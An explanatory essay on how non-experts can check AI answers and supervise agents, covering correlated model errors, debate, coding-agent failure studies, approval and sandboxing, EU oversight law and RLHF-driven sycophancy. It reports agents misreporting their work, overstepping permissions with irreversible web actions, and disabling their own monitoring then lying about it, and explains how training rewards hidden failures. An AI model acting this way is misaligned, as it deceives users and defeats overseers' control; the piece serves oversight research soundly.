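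A reader can also compare the explanation with the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is just under half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this, and none of the 12 right ones did. The check takes seconds, but it would have missed the other nine wrong explanations.

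Asking the same question in several new conversations can expose an error in a calculation if the answers differ. Agreement is weaker evidence for a factual claim, because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time. Asking for the best case against the answer may help slightly, though there is little evidence for this.

People checking an answer online should look for evidence they would expect to find if it were wrong. The freelancers tended to look up the claims in GPT-4's answer and took each match as support. Someone with a legal question could instead search for cases in which the court decided the other way. If they don't know what such a case would look like, finding none should make them only slightly more confident in the answer.

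The dose of labetalol is easy to check because the manufacturer's leaflet gives the usual range, and a reader would quickly see that a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day is outside it. The leaflet isn't enough to decide whether this patient should take the drug at all, because that depends on their other illnesses and medicines. A reader who doesn't know which of those matter needs to ask a doctor or a pharmacist.

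## Calling on other judges: experts, second models and debate

A patient who asks a pharmacist about labetalol can judge the pharmacist instead of the answer. But if the pharmacist and a chatbot disagree, the patient has to decide which to believe. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can make this choice reasonably without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the rivals give, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests that might bias a rival, and track records. Goldman was writing about people, but users can find evidence of each kind about an AI system. Much of it is less useful than it would be for a person. A track record can be more informative, though, because a user can have a chatbot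 answer sixty test questions within an hour, which a juror cannot do with an expert witness.

### Benchmark scores as credentials

In Goldman's account, credentials are a form of agreement. A pharmacist has a licence because established experts examined and approved their knowledge and methods. AI models have benchmark scores instead. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why a high score may not mean good work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and many compare new models with older ones rather than with people. Developers also sometimes train a model for the benchmark, "like a high school student being taught to the SAT".

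The three work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and they tested models on jobs the group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither they nor four other models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Measured against that standard, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, a gap that did not show up in the index.

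### What agreement is worth

Most people would feel more confident if the pharmacist and the chatbot agreed, and usually they should. Goldman describes an exception, in which a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Each disciple is as reliable as the guru, but hearing the same opinion from ten of them gives no more reason to accept it than hearing it once.

More generally, suppose X has given an answer and Y agrees. Y's agreement should raise one's confidence only if

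P(Y agrees | X is right) > P(Y agrees | X is wrong).

A disciple agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so the two probabilities are equal. They are also equal for someone who follows X only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same in both cases. Goldman calls both people non-discriminating reflectors.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. If disciples chose their guru carefully, a large following would be some evidence that the guru is reliable. But it would still be poor evidence about whether the guru has made a mistake this time, which is what someone checking a particular answer wants to know.

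Two AI models aren't fully independent, though one rarely just repeats the other's answers. Suppose models A and B each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The value of their agreement depends on how many of A's 10 errors B also makes.

| | B's errors are independent of A's | B makes 6 of A's 10 errors | B makes all of A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 | 10 |
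| They disagree | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 98.8% | 93.5% | 90% |

If the models' errors are independent, they agree on 82 questions and are right on 81 of them. If they share 6 errors, they agree on 92 and are right on 86, so asking B cuts the chance of error from 10% to 6.5% when the two agree. This helps, but far less than most people would expect from a second opinion.

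In the middle column, the 8 disagreements may be more useful than the agreements. A reader who checks only those 8 questions can find 4 of A's 10 errors. The reader cannot settle them by siding with B, because B is wrong on the other 4.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers usually measure the overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if two models share only as many errors as chance would produce and 1 if they make exactly the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects the two. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

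p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.46 on a mix of older benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. In the example above, a correlation of 0.46 means that B repeats 52% of A's errors and that a shared answer is right 94.3% of the time. At 0.38, the figures are 44% and 95.0%. The middle column is therefore somewhat pessimistic, but much closer to these measurements than the column for independent errors.

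Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

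9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, the result never exceeds about 2.6, however many models one adds. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right in practically every such case. The panel's majority vote was no better than the best single model, and on another collection of sentences it was clearly worse, at 77.7% against 84.2%. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable. The models are also no longer the newest.

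In a larger pool of 67 models, Chen found 17 mathematics problems out of 330 (5.2%) that no model solved. This was more than twice as many as Chen had expected from pairwise correlations. Neither voting among the models nor picking the best one for each question could have produced the right answer to these problems.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to get a second opinion from a different company's model. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim, using 15 models with public parameters, some of them small. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' verdicts. The two models' accuracy mattered more than whether they were related.

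Models from different companies may not be independent, either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined cases where two models both answered a four-option question wrongly. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. One model from Google and another from the company Writer did so more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a second opinion may lose some of its value as models improve.

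Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three quarters of a set of graduate-level science questions. Of those consistent answers, 48% were wrong. A smaller model in the same family was less consistent but about as accurate. Newer models get far more of these questions right, but a model can still give a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

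Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. The tester asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models reject the true claim, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

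### A person as the second judge

People make different mistakes from models, so a person can be a useful second judge even if they are less accurate overall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Participants recruited online, without special fact-checking training, judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI system did the same using web searches. The researchers ran the system 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the system's confidence.

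Ding found this kind of self-agreement unreliable, but it worked fairly well here, perhaps because the system could search the web for evidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the participants. Jain and colleagues therefore used the participants' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest.

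| Who judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The combination beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 62% limit because it was one of the best on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

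The last row comes from experiments on what to show people. Different groups saw different parts of the AI's work on the sentences it was unsure about. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected from web pages were right 73.3% of the time. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was correct, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

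People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and their overall performance did not reliably improve. Similarly, readers in the animal-conservation experiment described earlier caught more errors with three paragraphs of the source than with an AI's explanation.

The benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of participants again after more practice, individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right without help. Letting people decide the uncertain cases still improved on the AI alone, but showing them evidence no longer made a difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. An organisation that sets up such a system would have to keep testing it.

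A 2026 follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, covered more kinds of question and was less encouraging. It used 1,586 questions on scientific knowledge, facts, long texts and detecting deception. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and people's majority votes were right 49.9% of the time. Combining the two by confidence gave 69.3%, only 0.4 points more than GPT-5-mini alone.

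Choosing between people's answers and the model's could not have helped much, because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect way of choosing would have been right on only about 78%. The model's confidence didn't identify the questions where people did better, because it was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right. DeepMind's system had worked because its confidence was mostly lower where it was more likely to be wrong.

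Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But they improved mainly by adopting correct answers the model had suggested, and did not become significantly better at overruling it when it was wrong.

### Interests, and preference for one's own work

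Goldman thinks a novice choosing between rival experts should put less trust in one who has something to gain. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since an interest can distort an honest opinion too. Goldman worries more about a bias that an entire field shares, because a novice who asks other members of the field will get answers with the same bias.

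A chatbot isn't paid for giving a particular answer, though the company that trained it may have a stake in questions about its own products or its competitors. Researchers have measured bias most clearly when models judge work like their own. Developers often use models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key and marking other models against it. The judges scored less accurate models too highly, especially models from the judge's own provider.

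Shared errors alone can produce this apparent favouritism. If the judge and the other model make the same mistake in a physics problem, the judge marks the wrong answer as right. It also marks down a better model for correct answers that it would have got wrong itself. A user who has a cheap model check an expensive one should therefore expect some mistaken objections. Accepting all of them can give worse results than simply trusting the better model.

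In Epoch's tests on real work, models preferred their own output to better human work. Someone who asks a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's should give little weight to the answer. Removing the names may not help much, because whatever leads a model to write in a certain way probably also leads it to rate such writing highly. A report or a design, unlike a physics problem, has no answer key that would reveal the bias, so a person who knows what the work is for has to compare the two drafts.

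### What sixty correct answers prove

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use them even if they couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because a statement can be esoteric at one time, meaning that only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric, or open to anyone, at another. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a novice can conclude that this person knows something, without knowing how they make the predictions. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repairs work.

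Many of an AI system's answers can be checked sooner or later. A forecast comes due, a repaired machine runs or doesn't, and a proof checker can settle some mathematical questions immediately. A small law firm could also test a model on sixty old questions that a specialist has already answered. The questions should come from the firm's own files, since published questions and their answers may have been in the model's training data.

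Suppose the firm draws the sixty questions at random and the model gets all of them right. If its true error rate is e, the probability of such a run is

(1 − e)⁶⁰.

For an error rate of 5% this is 0.046, so the model would still have about a 1 in 22 chance of a perfect score. The probability is 5% when e is 4.9%, so the firm can rule out error rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If it then asks a thousand similar questions, nearly fifty wrong answers would be consistent with the perfect score.

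As a rule of thumb, n correct answers in a row rule out error rates above about 3/n. With sixty answers, that limit is 5% if all are correct and nearly 8% if one is wrong. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. A disastrous error that happens once in 500 answers would probably not appear in a test of either size.

The calculation also assumes the checking is perfect. If the person marking the answers notices only half of the errors, sixty apparently correct answers are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test, so sixty routine questions about tenancy deposits don't show how a model would handle an unusual inheritance.

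A developer may also replace the model. Goldman thinks it reasonable to give some trust to people trained by proven experts, and one could treat a new version of a proven model similarly. But the new version may fail on different questions, and rerunning the sixty questions takes little work once somebody has collected the answers.

### Debate between models

Debate, a method of scalable oversight that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on the remaining kind of evidence in Goldman's list, the rivals' arguments. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that the opponent will find a weak point in a wrong answer, so the judge has to examine only that point instead of the entire subject.

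Suppose one system argues that the usual starting dose of labetalol is 500 mg twice a day, and the other quotes the manufacturer's leaflet, which gives 100 mg. The judge can check the leaflet and decide which system is right without knowing any pharmacology. Goldman would call this direct justification, because the judge can see for themselves that the decisive premise is true and that it supports the conclusion.

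If the systems instead disagree about whether a particular patient should take the drug at all, and each describes a plausible effect on the heart, the judge can't check either account. The judge has to rely on indirect justification, which means inferring from how two people argue that one of them knows more. Goldman thinks this can be reasonable, for example when one expert can rebut everything the other presents and the other never offers a rebuttal. But he warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. Language models can write a fluent reply to almost any objection, true or false, so having an answer to everything is weaker evidence of knowledge in a model than in a person.

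*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises promising early experiments from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single system argue for one answer. The same judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more capable. This matters for scalable oversight because it suggests that better systems could make judging easier. However, the single system was assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer, whereas users can normally accept the system's own best answer.

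According to Jain and colleagues' review of the research, debate has helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not. For example, if only the debaters have read a text, a quotation from it can decide the question. In Jain and colleagues' own experiment, one group could search the web for themselves and also saw two complete AI reports on each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This group did no better or worse than people without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and significantly worse than people who saw only the evidence. The researchers think the participants may have ignored the reports.

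The experiments with two-sided arguments described in the previous section had similarly modest results. In all of them, each side presented its case once. A longer debate, in which each side has to answer the other's objections, might do better, but these results give no evidence that it would.

A judge can reach the correct verdict without following the argument. *FindTheFlaws* collects problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, along with wrong solutions whose errors experts have marked or described. Some of its programming examples contain an argument that rightly calls a program faulty but blames the wrong part of it. A judge who accepts such an argument is scored as correct, but may be just as easily persuaded by an argument against a program that works. Researchers can use the experts' notes to test whether debaters point out real flaws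 as the questions get harder, or only become more persuasive.

Someone who has two chatbots argue a question can apply a simple version of this test by writing down the statement that decided the matter for them and checking it outside the debate. This takes a few minutes if the statement is a quotation, a date or a sum. If they cannot name such a statement, or have no way to check it, they were probably persuaded by how well one side argued.

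## Supervising an agent that acts and reports on itself

Suppose the Romanian teacher asks an agent to delete duplicate students from the school's records and email every parent who hasn't paid for a trip. The agent reports that it has deleted 14 duplicates and sent 32 reminders. In her trips application, a query for unpaid students listed everyone who had signed up. That error only displayed a wrong list, but an agent acting on the list would send payment reminders to parents who had already paid, and the teacher couldn't take the emails back by rejecting the agent's work.

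The report also leaves out most of what she needs to know. It may condense hundreds of commands into two sentences, and the system that did the work also wrote the report. Some of the 14 duplicates might be different children who share a name. To find out, she would have to compare the deleted records with the originals, if those still exist.

### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied how agents go wrong in ordinary use, using logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. In about 12,200 sessions, developers used the agent inside a code editor. In the rest, they typed requests at a command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs.

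A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and picked out the places where a developer corrected the agent or complained, quoting the session as evidence. A second pass discarded candidates that the conversation did not support, reducing 29,896 candidates to 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

The model then labelled each episode. The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels.

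| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

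One developer asked for a very small change, to let a database column accept empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration of the database, even though the request set a clear limit. Another asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, but didn't spell that out, and got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled.

False reports usually presented partial or untested work as finished. An agent would announce that an upload or a set of tests had succeeded, and the developer would reply that it hadn't. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint, often while claiming to have followed it. The figures work out to about 18 false reports per 100 sessions. The research group Transluce separately analyzed one of the same collections of logs and found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of sessions, so the rate depends heavily on what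 one counts.

Lasting damage was rare. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's lost time and trust. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a working program. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent publishing a release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work. The model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, but lasting damage would still be rare if the true number were several times higher.

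Tang and colleagues could tell from the logs how the problem ended in only 9% of episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. This difference is partly due to their method, because they looked for objections and so would have missed most errors that an agent fixed before anyone complained.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of those episodes. The share of broken constraints rose in both editor and command-line sessions. The rise in the share of false reports is not statistically significant in either group alone, so it may partly reflect growing use of the command line, where false reports are more common.

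### Errors that nobody objected to

The study counts only errors that a developer noticed and mentioned to the agent. It would have missed the failure described earlier, in which the shop owner read "Discount applied!" and was satisfied. If users could not check any of the agent's work, the study would record almost no errors, however many the agent made.

This also makes the trend harder to interpret. Suppose agents make 100 errors in one year and users notice 50. The next year they make 80 errors, but users check less and notice only 20. Complaints fall by 60%, while unnoticed errors rise from 50 to 60. Agents did improve during the study, so errors probably did decline, but complaint logs cannot measure by how much.

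Some evidence of unnoticed errors comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which analysed almost 18,000 sessions in a newer version of a collection that Tang and colleagues had used. In the Claude Code sessions, developers objected to roughly 46% of the agent's responses, whether the agent wrote nearly all the code or only part of it. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways, and scanners flag some harmless code. Still, the developers whose code had the most flaws did not object more often than the others.

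The share of an agent's code that people keep is another rough measure of its quality. In the first version of the collection, from April 2026, 44% of the lines that agents wrote survived into a commit, a saved version of the project. In the September version, 59% did. That version covers 707 projects instead of 205 and a different mix of agents, so the increase doesn't show how much agents improved. Developers left out about 30% of the lines, and agents rewrote most of the others that didn't survive.

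Code survived more often when the agent wrote nearly all of it (65%) than when the developer wrote some too (56%). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could be because the code was better or because developers scrutinized it less. The data also omit sessions in which a developer abandoned everything the agent had done.

How long the code lasts after a commit is harder to establish. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that the answer often depends on how one defines and counts surviving lines. It found no sign that agents' code needs more bug fixes than people's. But people still did most of the upkeep, making 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code.

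### Approving each step

A user can insist on approving every action before it happens. Claude Code long worked this way by default, asking before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them. An experiment in the same report is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command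 appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their own projects. The artificial environment explains less well why the same kind of tester refused fewer commands later in a session.

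The check has been the default for most individual and team subscribers since August. It lets ordinary actions through and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The safety company Apollo Research tested it with deliberately hostile actions, and it missed 7% of them even after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

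People seem to pay more attention to plans than to commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, about 15% of the interruptions came just as the agent finished a plan, although that step made up only 0.1% of its actions. Many of these users may have changed their minds, so the figures don't show that they caught errors. But a plan is written in ordinary language, and users see it before the agent changes anything. The teacher could not judge a deletion command, but if she read in a plan that the agent would delete students with matching names, she would know at once that this was wrong.

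She could approve the plan, let the agent do the routine work, and ask it to stop again before anything that affects other people. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* works in a similar way. He runs three or four sessions at once and checks them when he needs to, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

### Limiting access and keeping a way back

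Someone who approves dangerous commands out of habit needs protection that doesn't depend on their attention. One such protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent from reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new thing the agent is allowed to do.

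Access limits also matter because an agent may take more access than it needs. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to arrange access for reading billing records, and it chose a role with full control of the account. The automated check stopped it. If Claude hadn't had permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even without the check.

The teacher could give her agent a copy of the student records and let it write the reminders but not send them. If it merged the records of two children with the same name, she would still have the original. She should keep that original where the agent cannot change it, because agents rewrote a project's saved history in some of the worst episodes in Tang and colleagues' study. Once she is satisfied with the agent's work, she can replace the old records and send the reminders herself.

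Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken actions it should not have on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company said the cases it had found had minimal impact. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Restoring files on Anthropic's computers would not have withdrawn the tip.

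*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. An agent meant to do online research would be useless without the web, but for other work, this restriction prevents a whole class of irreversible actions without relying on anyone to notice them in time.

### Asking for evidence instead of a summary

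ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases OpenAI disclosed that month, in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. It did not consider the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

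A user could not have found out what had changed by asking that agent, but could have by comparing the project's files before and after. In general, a record made by ordinary software is better evidence than an agent's account. The harness receives the real output of every command, so it can keep a log that doesn't depend on how the model describes that output. The log should be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

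People who can't read such logs can ask for evidence about things they do know. The teacher could ask to see each of the 14 pairs of records side by side, with dates of birth, and look for pairs that are really two different children. For the reminders, she could ask for the 32 names and compare them with the school's bank statement, which the agent had no part in writing. This would take her perhaps 15 minutes, and she would discover that the agent had mistakenly listed everyone who had signed up.

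The evidence covers only what she asked about. All 14 deletions could be right while other duplicates remain, and the list of reminders doesn't include parents the agent should have written to but didn't. She can check for missed reminders by looking on the list for a few families she knows haven't paid.

### Reviewing a sample closely

An agent that does 200 small jobs a month will produce more evidence than most people can read. Its supervisor can instead choose some finished jobs at random and review them thoroughly. Suppose 10 of the 200 contain a serious error. A review of 20 jobs has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a review of 40 has about a 90% chance.

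On average, though, a review of 20 jobs will include only one of the 10 faulty ones. Sampling can show whether an agent is reliable enough for a kind of work, but it leaves most individual errors in place, so anything irreversible or dangerous still needs its own check. The sample also has to be random, because a supervisor who picks the jobs that are easiest to check will learn little about the others.

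This method suits people who lack expertise, since they can pay a specialist to review 20 jobs even if they could not afford to have all 200 reviewed. The specialist should see the request and the result before reading the agent's report, because in the experiments described earlier, people who read an AI's explanation or verdict first caught fewer of its errors.

### What EU law asks of an overseer

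The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that builds someone's web shop would normally be outside this group. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The company that supplies a high-risk system must make it possible for the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

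- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override a particular output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) then requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

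These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, postponing them for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

Noticing when to stop a system or set aside its output is harder than doing so, which takes only authority. Suppose a hospital uses a system to rank applicants for nursing jobs. A head nurse who knows nothing about AI can see that it has put an excellent candidate near the bottom. She is unlikely to notice that it ranks applicants from one district slightly lower than others, because that shows only in figures for hundreds of applications. She could probably oversee the system if the hospital gave her those figures and someone to explain them. A person who knew neither nursing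 nor statistics would be an overseer in name only, and the hospital would struggle to show that they had the competence Article 26(2) requires.

Telling people about automation bias may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the supplier and does not adequately address design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. In Anthropic's experiment, the number of earlier requests was one such condition. An employer who has one person handle fifty approval requests an hour may satisfy the law's wording on awareness and still get very little oversight.

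When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If both were as inattentive as the testers and erred independently, together they would catch about 25% of the wrong matches, compared with 14% for one person. The real rates will differ because the testers were checking commands rather than faces, but adding a second tired overseer helps less than adding one who has time to look.

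### Whether delegating erodes the skill to supervise

People used to learn what they needed to know to supervise a piece of work by doing it themselves, and some evidence suggests that delegating weakens that knowledge. Participants in *(Im)Paired Programming* understood the code they built with agents less well. They would find it harder to supervise later changes to that code, but this does not show that they became worse programmers. Fawzy and colleagues found that people who code more by hand also check AI's code more, but this may be because careful people prefer to write more of their own code.

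However, Google DeepMind's fact-checking participants got better at judging sentences without help after more practice. Checking an AI's work can itself be practice, at least for people who form their own judgement of each item. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' logs did not become passive either. They interrupted the agent about as often as before, even though the share of sessions in which it wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50% between February and September 2026. But new people kept joining the collection, so a stable average could hide a decline in interruptions among those who had delegated longest.

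None of these studies tested people's unaided skill before and after months of delegating and compared them with others who kept working by hand. An organisation can run a simpler test on its own staff, adapted from Anthropic's experiment, by occasionally putting a known, harmless error into the work and recording whether the supervisor finds it. If supervisors find fewer of these errors over time, they may need to review fewer items or do some of the work by hand again.

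## What approval by people who cannot check teaches a model

A supervisor who approves faulty work lets one mistake through. If a developer then trains a model on that approval, the model becomes more likely to make the same kind of mistake for everyone who uses it.

### From comparisons to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two answers to the same request and choosing the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

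P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of about 1.39 means 80%. The developer then has the first model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read these answers, so the developer can score far more than people could.

Most methods also stop the model from moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result of doing this perfectly. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

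old probability × e^(βr),

where r is its score and β is the strength of the training.

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that copies payments from a bank statement into a school's records, but three lines of the statement are unreadable. Nine times out of ten, the model writes a program that copies the rest and reports that three payments are missing. The other time, it writes one that skips the three lines and displays "All payments imported". Raters who see only the message prefer this second program 80% of the time, because it seems to have done the whole job. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of getting that program by four. If the raters compared the records with the statement and preferred the first program 80% of the time, each unit would divide those odds by four.

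| Strength of training (β) | Programs that hide the gap, if raters see only the message | If raters also check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 3% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.2% |

The raters chose the message they thought was better, without meaning to reward hiding the gap, and training made that kind of message more common. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when raters see only part of what happened.

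### Preferences for agreement and length

Raters can also favour features that have little to do with correctness. They tend to prefer longer answers, so models become wordier. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the measured gain from preference training to length.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or challenge. For each one, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies to one of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, it agreed with the user more often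 the more replies they generated. On the other prompts, generating more replies made agreement rarer. Training can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on what the raters preferred.

Some raters may choose agreement because it seems kinder. Others may share the user's mistake, so the correction looks wrong to them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but did not test this.

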